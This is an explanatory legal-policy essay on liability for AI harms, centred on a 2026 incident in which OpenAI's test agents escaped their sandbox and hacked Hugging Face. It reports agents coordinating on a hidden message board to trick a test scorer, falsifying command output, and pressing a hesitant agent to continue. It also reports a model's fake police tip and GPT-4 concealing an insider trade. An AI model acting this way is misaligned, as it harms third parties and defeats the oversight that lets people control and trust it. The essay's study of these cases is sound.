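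The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, without proof of carelessness. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and manufacturers cannot exclude their liability to victims by contract.

A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider what effect the product's ability to learn after sale may have. The manufacturer generally remains liable for defects that arise later from software or updates it controls. The maker of Matthias's lift could therefore no longer avoid liability simply by showing that the system had changed its own settings since installation.

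The directive also makes proof easier. If a manufacturer disobeys a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely. These rules would help claimants when evidence is hidden, but they might not help the families in the example above, who had only a 30% chance of being right.

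Manufacturers can still avoid liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a country removes this defence. This makes foresight relevant again, though the standard is demanding. The defence should fail for known dangers, such as excessive attachment to a chatbot, but might succeed for a new kind of failure.

The directive also has more serious limits. It does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so it does little to help victims when a manufacturer cannot pay damages. Its recitals say that information is not a product, so European courts may have to distinguish between an app and its words, a distinction that troubled the court in Florida. The directive also does not cover discrimination, so an applicant whom a recruitment program unfairly rejects will still have to rely on equality law, often without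 the help with evidence that the withdrawn directive would have offered.

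## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not yet released these agents to the public, unlike the products in the chatbot lawsuits, and nobody at the company had told them to break in. A person who did the same would almost certainly have committed a crime, but hacking law is written for break-ins that somebody intended.

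### What happened in July 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of what followed.

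The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents given these tasks set up a hidden message board, reached the internet and looked for the answers there.

OpenAI asked two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most had already found the right answer by cheating but expected the scorer to detect this. OpenAI says its version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

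The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login details. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
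| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashes an internal service. The security team repairs it, which happens to erase the message board, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it makes the connection with Hugging Face |
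| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack about nine days after the break-in began, and four days after Hugging Face announced it. In the meantime, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Anthropic and Meta have said that their AI systems also hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

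### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The most important sign was probably the discovery in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. KPBS reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

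OpenAI probably could not have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face to fool a scorer. But it was training agents to break into computers, had weakened their safeguards, and had seen at least one reach the internet without permission. These facts make a strong case for responsibility under Hilbert's approach, which depends on whether a kind of failure was foreseeable. OpenAI also had the power to stop the tests, so conditions 1 and 2 were largely met.

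The public knows much more about the agents than about OpenAI's managers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which a court would most need to know about.

### Intent under federal hacking law

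The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Hugging Face had not authorised the agents, so the main difficulty in applying the Act is intent.

OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack practice programs, which is lawful. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so that someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder. But intent transfers only if it was criminal to begin with, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI had criminal intent.

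The agents' reasoning looks more incriminating, since one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". A note like that would help a prosecutor convict a human hacker, but the Act punishes people and organisations, and an AI agent is neither. The pricing experiments also gave reason to doubt that a model's stated reasons fully explain what it does.

A prosecutor could instead try to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed this when a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals. But courts have been reluctant to establish a company's intent by combining what several innocent employees each knew. Even if its employees' knowledge were combined, OpenAI may only have been careless.

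The Act also lets victims sue, but it rules out civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. Congress added this exclusion in 2001, after owners of Toshiba laptops used the Act to sue over a faulty disk controller. Hugging Face would most naturally complain that OpenAI carelessly designed its agents and the environment meant to contain them, which comes close to what the Act excludes. Hugging Face could reply that the real fault was how OpenAI ran the test, but it would still have to prove an intentional intrusion.

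Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later indicated that it would not take legal action.

Liability therefore depends on the victim's willingness to sue as well as on the six conditions. A company that does business with AI developers may have good commercial reasons not to sue.

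### A lawsuit by someone who was not hacked

On 29 September 2026 a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. California Political Review reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that since Hugging Face would not sue, it was important that "somebody do it".

LASST relies on California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Knowledge is generally easier to prove than purpose. LASST alleges that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

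Wilful blindness is a demanding standard. The US Supreme Court held in a 2011 patent case that a person must believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. According to OpenAI, one team noticed the message board, but the leaders responsible for security never understood what it meant. This looks more like bad communication than deliberate ignorance. Internal emails might show otherwise, so LASST's best chance may be to get far enough for a court to order OpenAI to disclose them.

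LASST must also show that it has standing to sue. The computer crime statute lets the owner or lessee of the computer or data involved bring a civil claim. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports LASST's claim that it had to "divert resources from its normal activities" to educate regulators and the public about the attack.

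This argument has some support in case law. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to a policy of the insurer's that threatened its mission. But OpenAI can reply that warning people about dangerous technology is part of LASST's normal work, not a diversion from it.

*OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission or engaging in unfair business practices. The ban on knowing access might achieve little, since OpenAI could obey it and still fail to notice the next escape. The ban on unfair practices could matter more if the court used it to require specific changes to testing. OpenAI calls the suit "completely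 without merit".

### What section 1714.46 settles

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. Under its main provision, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

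OpenAI cannot avoid liability through the superseding-cause defence that Scherer feared, which would treat the agents as independent wrongdoers whose decision to attack relieves the company of responsibility.

Although the section removes a defence, LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. If an engineer testifies that nobody at the company knew agents had reached Hugging Face, OpenAI could argue that this is evidence about knowledge, which the section does not forbid, while LASST could argue that it is the forbidden defence in different words. The courts will have to decide how much the section forbids, and their decision may matter more to OpenAI than any other part of the case.

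A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If Hugging Face had sued, for example, OpenAI could have pointed to the flaws in Hugging Face's software that let the agents in. The section also does not specify how a developer and a deployer should share responsibility. It concerns harm to the claimant, and LASST's diverted staff time is a much less direct harm than a break-in.

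### California's own suit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance (roughly, an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort). He does not face LASST's difficulty over standing, because the state can bring both claims without having lost money. Neither claim generally requires proof that OpenAI intended the attack.

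*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that Bonta cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks.

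California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. According to Johnson, the complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even an authority that could legally demand evidence was poorly informed (condition 5).

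According to KPBS, OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that all the large developers have found, and that it has cooperated with the attorney general. The first point may help to show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did without them. And if every large developer has found the problem, it is harder for any of them to call it unforeseeable.

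Some courts distrust public nuisance claims because they are so flexible. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid marketing, partly because such claims could make almost any manufacturer liable for a social problem.

The penalties alone would hardly deter OpenAI. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more than the penalties.

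### Florida and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida's suit began before the intrusion and mainly concerns other conduct. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* says the state wants to stop OpenAI from collecting children's data without parental consent and from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

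On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, Lotz reports. This is by far the most drastic request in any of these cases. Courts usually fit an order to the alleged wrong, so a court may hesitate to halt the development of new models because of how a company advertised an existing one.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. One of its officials confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC can demand documents without first proving a violation, which could help fill the gaps in what regulators know. But it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice.

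| Case | Where it stood in December 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LASST's suit | No trial | Showing that LASST may sue and that OpenAI acted knowingly |
| California's suit | No trial, since the state had filed it only the month before | Persuading a court that careless testing is a public nuisance or an unfair practice |
| Florida's suit | No trial | Connecting a halt in development to claims about ChatGPT's marketing |
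| FTC investigation | Apparently no charges | Limited power to fine for a first violation |

### A crime without a culprit, or a tool with an owner

Stanciuc quotes remarks to Bloomberg by Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses. Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law".

Others think the law already has an answer, because an agent is legally a tool of whoever runs it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It adds that a malfunction has the same legal consequences whether or not anyone anticipated it. LASST similarly says that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct.

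The two views are partly compatible. If agents are tools, the intrusion counts as something OpenAI did, but this does not mean OpenAI had the intent that a crime requires. If you forget the handbrake and your car rolls down a hill into somebody's house, you have damaged the house but not committed burglary. So Weil seems right about crimes that depend on intent or knowledge, and his critics about liability for carelessness.

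That still leaves a gap, though a smaller one. Many losses from an intrusion are purely financial, and negligence law often does not compensate people for those. Similarly, knowingly making a false report is a crime, but if no person knew about the fake police tip, it may be hard to say who committed the crime.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest that courts hold the people and companies behind a program to an objective standard of conduct instead of searching for the program's intent. This would suit civil law well, but it is less attractive for serious crimes, because a company or an engineer could be punished for somewhat careless testing as if they had planned a break-in.

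### Kolt on supervising AI agents

Employers have always had to control workers who know more than they do and may pursue other aims. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that the traditional solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail for AI agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

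Incentives work on employees who care about their pay and reputation, but an AI agent has no salary to lose. Its developer can reward behaviour during training, but may reward the wrong thing. OpenAI found that some complex forms of cheating became more common during one training run, and that the training had reinforced them.

Monitoring has to keep up with the agents. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages during the period METR and Redwood studied, roughly one every nine seconds for a week. Nobody could have read them all in time to find the ones that mattered. Other AI systems can monitor the agents, but somebody has to act on their warnings. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected another escape within minutes on 20 September, but the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. The shortage of time (condition 6) was therefore in the response,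 which a company can automate.

The records may also be unreliable. According to Greenblatt, more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified output, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The cases the investigators found were obvious tests, but a supervisor could not assume that future cases would be.

Enforcement deters employees because they can lose their jobs or go to prison. Threatening an AI agent with either would make little sense, so enforcement has to target a person or a company. Kolt accepts this and proposes new legal and technical infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and assign liability for them.

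His point about opacity fits this incident less well than his point about speed. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and could often tell from them why an agent had joined the attack. Few employers have comparable records of why their staff misbehaved. But investigators read this reasoning only after the attack, and future agents may not write down their reasoning so openly.

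### New legislation or existing lawsuits

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act. As Stanciuc describes it, the bill would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The bill would fill much of the gap in federal hacking law, because a claimant would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the attack.

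The bill could also complicate safety tests. OpenAI weakened the limits on its models to learn how dangerous they were. A developer that always kept those limits in place might never find out. Courts would therefore need to interpret "reasonable limits" to include secure testing environments and good monitoring, as well as restrictions on the model itself. The bill would also not address harms other than hacking, such as the fake police tip.

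The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. A reasonable argument for this view is that a court can examine what a company knew and did, whereas a regulator would have to predict which precautions future agents will need.

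But the argument holds only if someone sues and the law then provides a remedy. In this case the victim chose not to sue, and the main hacking law does not clearly apply. Representative Trahan's strict liability bill would help with the second problem but not the first.

The administration has also found that lawsuits alone do not give it enough information. In October its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm. A duty to report is a typical example of regulation before the fact. But according to KPBS, the agreement on responsible development that leading companies had signed at the White House is not binding.

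### Agents that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their users but break the law for them.

They also propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or full legal personality. This would partly answer Weil. If an agent could itself violate a hacking law, a court could establish a violation without identifying a guilty employee, then hold the company responsible roughly as it holds employers responsible for their staff. The agent would need no assets of its own, which avoids the main objection to electronic persons.

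The proposal has some technical support, since language models know a great deal of law. GPT-4 scored above the pass mark on an American bar exam in 2023. Some of OpenAI's agents also recognised the problem. One reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

That exchange also shows why knowing the law is not enough. The agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" then noted that it might still lead to a solution. GPT-4 behaved similarly in a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, where it acted as a stock trader under pressure to improve its results. It often traded on an illegal inside tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Developers would have to train agents to stop when they recognise a violation and to keep refusing when other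 agents urge them on.

Several other difficulties remain:

- Legal duties are often vague. Even courts disagree about when access to a computer is unauthorised, and an agent may work across several countries with different rules.
- Many laws depend on intent or knowledge. O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could infer these from an agent's behaviour or use objective standards instead, but neither method is well tested.
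- An agent that refused whenever an action might be illegal would be of little use to security researchers, whose lawful work can look much like an attack.
- Obeying the law does not prevent lawful harm. A pricing program could refuse to join a cartel and still learn to keep prices high without an agreement.

A developer would also need a reason to build such agents, since some customers may prefer fewer refusals. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments could require proof before deployment in especially sensitive roles, such as exercising government power. This seems a sensible place to start, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. To prevent such harm, a rule would have to apply before a developer gives a model hacking tasks, even if the developer never intends to release the model.

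## Codes of ethics, licences and protest among engineers

Legislators may need years to write rules about hacking tests, but an engineer who thinks a test is dangerous can immediately refuse to run it. Professional duty works as a safeguard only if engineers foresee the harm and learn of it in time (conditions 1 and 6), have enough power to prevent it (condition 2), and are willing to act when their employer would prefer that they didn't.

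### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, has had a code of ethics since 1972. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether reading the code changes developers' decisions.

The researchers recruited 63 undergraduates and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations, most of them adapted from questions programmers had posted online. For each, participants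 chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, either for students or for professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal:

| Group | Would build software to cheat a test |
|---|---|
| Students with the code | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Students without it | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals with the code | 21 of 49 (43%) |
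| Professionals without it | 21 of 56 (38%) |

These figures involve an inference, because McNamara and colleagues do not label the two answers in their results. They report that 19 students recognised the Volkswagen story and that none of them would build the software. Only 16 of the 63 students did not choose the more popular answer, so at least some of those 19 chose it, and the less popular answer must have been to cheat.

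The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In this situation, the professionals' answers are consistent with anything from a 13-point fall in cheating to a 24-point rise. Participants without the code had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. All participants were only reporting what they would do, at an imaginary company that did nothing to enforce its code.

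The result is therefore good evidence that reading a code does not transform people's decisions, but weak evidence about the effect of a code that an employer enforces. Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cites a meta-analysis that may explain the difference. It found that codes had an effect only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

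The students who recognised the Volkswagen story were significantly less willing to cheat than the others. This suggests that teaching developers about past scandals could help, but Anandayuvaraj (2022), in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, notes that the sample was small. Students who follow such news may also already care more about ethics, and anyone who recognises the case knows which answer looks bad. A better test would randomly choose which students read the story.

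Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with AI developers. The closest later research is about what happens once an engineer has noticed a problem. In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21. Many had ethical concerns, but insecure jobs and their employers' incentives limited their ability to act on them.

### Engineers' objections at Volkswagen

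Volkswagen's diesel software detected when a car was in a laboratory test and reduced its emissions until the test ended. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and admitted that some engineers had objected to the software in 2006, and that a manager had told them to go ahead and not to get caught.

McNamara and colleagues point out that the engineers took their objections to management but not to the authorities. The objections therefore reached only people who had an interest in continuing the cheating, which went on until 2015. By 2017 it had cost the company $30 billion, and one study estimated that the extra pollution would cause 59 early deaths in the United States.

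Outsiders uncovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of the cars' emissions on the road, and Californian regulators began asking questions. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told the regulators about the cheating software. The regulators were by then threatening to withhold approval of the next year's diesel models, and the company soon admitted the truth.

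American courts sentenced two men to prison: James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software and later cooperated with prosecutors, for 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, for seven years. In Germany, the former head of Audi, Rupert Stadler, pleaded guilty in 2023 and received a suspended sentence. In 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison. Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, denied the charges against him, and the court halted his trial in 2024 because of his health.

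Prosecutors pursued much more senior people at Volkswagen than they did after Uber's crash in Tempe, partly because people at Volkswagen had plainly intended to deceive, which made the mental element of the crime easier to prove. Even so, the first prison sentence came about 11 years after the engineers objected.

### Why medical ethics works better

Doctors also have employers with budgets, but their code of ethics influences their conduct more. By 2019 at least 84 groups had published principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance was misleading because AI development lacked four things that make the principles work in medicine.

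| What medicine has | AI development in 2019, according to Mittelstadt | What had changed by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A common aim, the patient's health, and legal duties to the patient | Developers' main duties are to shareholders | OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which must weigh a public purpose against profit, but generally only shareholders can enforce this |
| A long history, with standards revised after scandals | No comparable history or shared idea of a good developer | There have been serious incidents to learn from, and a few norms are emerging |
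| Proven ways to apply principles, such as ethics committees and precedents | Words like "fairness" with no agreed meaning in practice | Developers routinely test for some dangers, such as hacking skills |
| Boards and courts that punish negligent doctors | Few penalties outside areas such as data protection | Companies face lawsuits and European fines, but individual developers still have no licence to lose |

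The clearest example of an emerging norm is that people should be able to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta jointly argued for preserving this ability, which was very useful after the attack on Hugging Face. However, The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in the summer of 2026 people at AI companies were discussing models that would write down fewer of their steps. No professional body could discipline a developer for building such a model, as a medical board could discipline a doctor who ignored an established norm.

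Progress on methods is also uneven. A test can score an AI's hacking ability, though ExploitGym shows that even a good test can be dangerous to run. Respect for human dignity is harder to measure, because people who agree that AI should show it may disagree about what that requires of a chatbot.

One objection to Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine is that medicine has also had terrible scandals, and that many hospitals and drug companies also seek profit. He replies that strict regulation of medical institutions protects patients, and that the profession developed standards for recognising negligence from past failures. His comparison is therefore a stronger argument for regulation than for better codes. He also wants to shift attention from the ethics of individual developers to that of their employers, since focusing on unethical individuals can distract from an unethical business.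 On that view, penalties for companies matter more than the lack of penalties for individuals.

### Licences for software engineers

The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but that person can keep working. An engineer whose job legally requires a licence has to stop work if she loses it. She can also tell her manager that anyone else with a licence would have to refuse an unsafe order too.

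The United States tried licensing software engineers and largely gave up. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and the ACM opposed the idea in 1999, arguing that the field was too immature for a licence to give the public real assurance. A national exam followed in 2013, but only 81 people took it over five sittings, and the organisation that ran it discontinued it after April 2019.

Few people took the exam, mainly because hardly any software jobs required it. Most states don't require a licence for engineers who work on their employer's products, so even an engineer who designs a car's brakes often doesn't need one.

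Mittelstadt would begin by licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Not everyone who writes software would then need a licence, but examiners would still need to know what competent practice is, which is much less settled for language models than for bridges.

Licensing a particular role might be more practical. For example, the law could require a licensed engineer to certify that a test environment is secure before agents receive hacking tasks. An engineer in that role at OpenAI would have had good reason to ask about the agent that reached the internet in May. But if the company controlled her budget and deadlines, she could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a risk she had little power to reduce.

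### The problem of many hands

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included programming errors, the removal of mechanical safety devices, poor testing and a slow response to the first reports. No single person's mistake seemed to account for the deaths.

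The problem also weakens engineers' motive to refuse work. Suppose 300 people work on a model, and one engineer declines to prepare a hacking test. Her manager gives the job to a colleague, and the test starts a day late. Any one of the 300 would change almost nothing by refusing alone, although the test could not happen if they all refused.

Nissenbaum did not accept this as an excuse. She thought several people could each be fully accountable for the same harm, and she proposed clear standards of care for programmers and strict liability for the makers of consumer software. The standards would make it easier to say what each contributor should have done.

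Modern AI development involves more people, because engineers build on models and code from other organisations. Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). The engineers often thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their power or not their job to answer.

The same arithmetic suggests a solution, since a company can replace one engineer far more easily than a thousand.

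### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew its contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

The protest at Google succeeded. The protesters had a specific demand, Google badly needed AI specialists, and the contract was tiny compared with its revenue. But the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, so the protest changed Google's conduct much more than the military's.

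In February 2025 Google removed its principle on weapons, which had lasted less than seven years, along with a similar one on surveillance. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Staff objected again, but the company did not reverse the decision. It had also become less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel.

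Collective action can therefore overcome the problem of many hands for a time, but unless a contract or law preserves the result, the company can reverse it once the protesters lose their leverage.

### The letter on pacing AI development

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI systems automate AI research, capabilities may grow faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to back international work on technology and institutions that could slow automated AI development if necessary, but they did not call for a pause.

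One version listed 1,171 signatories. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of staff at the leading companies. The commentator Zvi quotes her estimate in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed this letter, so it was hardly a protest against management like the one about Maven. The signatories saw competition as the main obstacle, because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. This is the problem of many hands at the level of companies. A developer that refuses to build a dangerous system may only change who builds it first, so even a unanimous workforce at one company might achieve little.

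The signatories disagreed about how to pace automated research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the new powers would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing might do more harm than good, but thought a plan would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

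OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The same week, Sam Altman said companies might have to pace AI development. But he was responding to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, so it is hard to know how much difference the letter made.

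Its clearest effect was to make it respectable for people inside the companies to talk about slowing down. It had much less effect on the law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no bill from the main bipartisan AI package in the House of Representatives had reached the floor by mid-September. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what they would do about AI. Amodei published proposals for legislation around the same time (Zvi, *AI #197*).

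### Resignations and dismissals

An employee who resigns can speak more freely, but may lose a lot by doing so. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million in shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, add that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then publicly demanded a "right to warn". These actions changed one company's contracts and made it easier for employees who left later to speak.

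Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. He warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The Wall Street Journal links his departure to Amodei's and Altman's later support for pacing. The resignation probably added pressure, but by then Amodei had signed the July letter and Altman had spoken in favour of pacing. Resigning also means that a worried employee can no longer see what is happening inside the company and object to it from there.

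Employees who stay risk being fired. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped lead the 2025 paper on reading models' reasoning, and Korbak had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

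The public evidence does not show who is right. The researchers deny leaking secrets and say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI may have reasons it cannot lawfully publish. Either way, the firings could discourage others from speaking up. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders.

In a letter to OpenAI's board, the three asked the company to honour its promise to admit outside safety auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable, and tell staff clearly how they may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations and had run a trial in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

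### Legal protection for whistleblowers

A whistleblower needs only to tell an authority that can act, even if she lacks the power to stop a project or the support of many colleagues. Whistleblowing therefore largely avoids the problem of many hands, and it can give regulators the knowledge they most often lack about what is happening inside a company (condition 5).

American laws on whistleblowing in private companies mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many dangerous AI practices are legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw the escape from OpenAI's test environment and warned the government. It is unclear whether the law would have protected her. European law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it also depends mainly on a breach.

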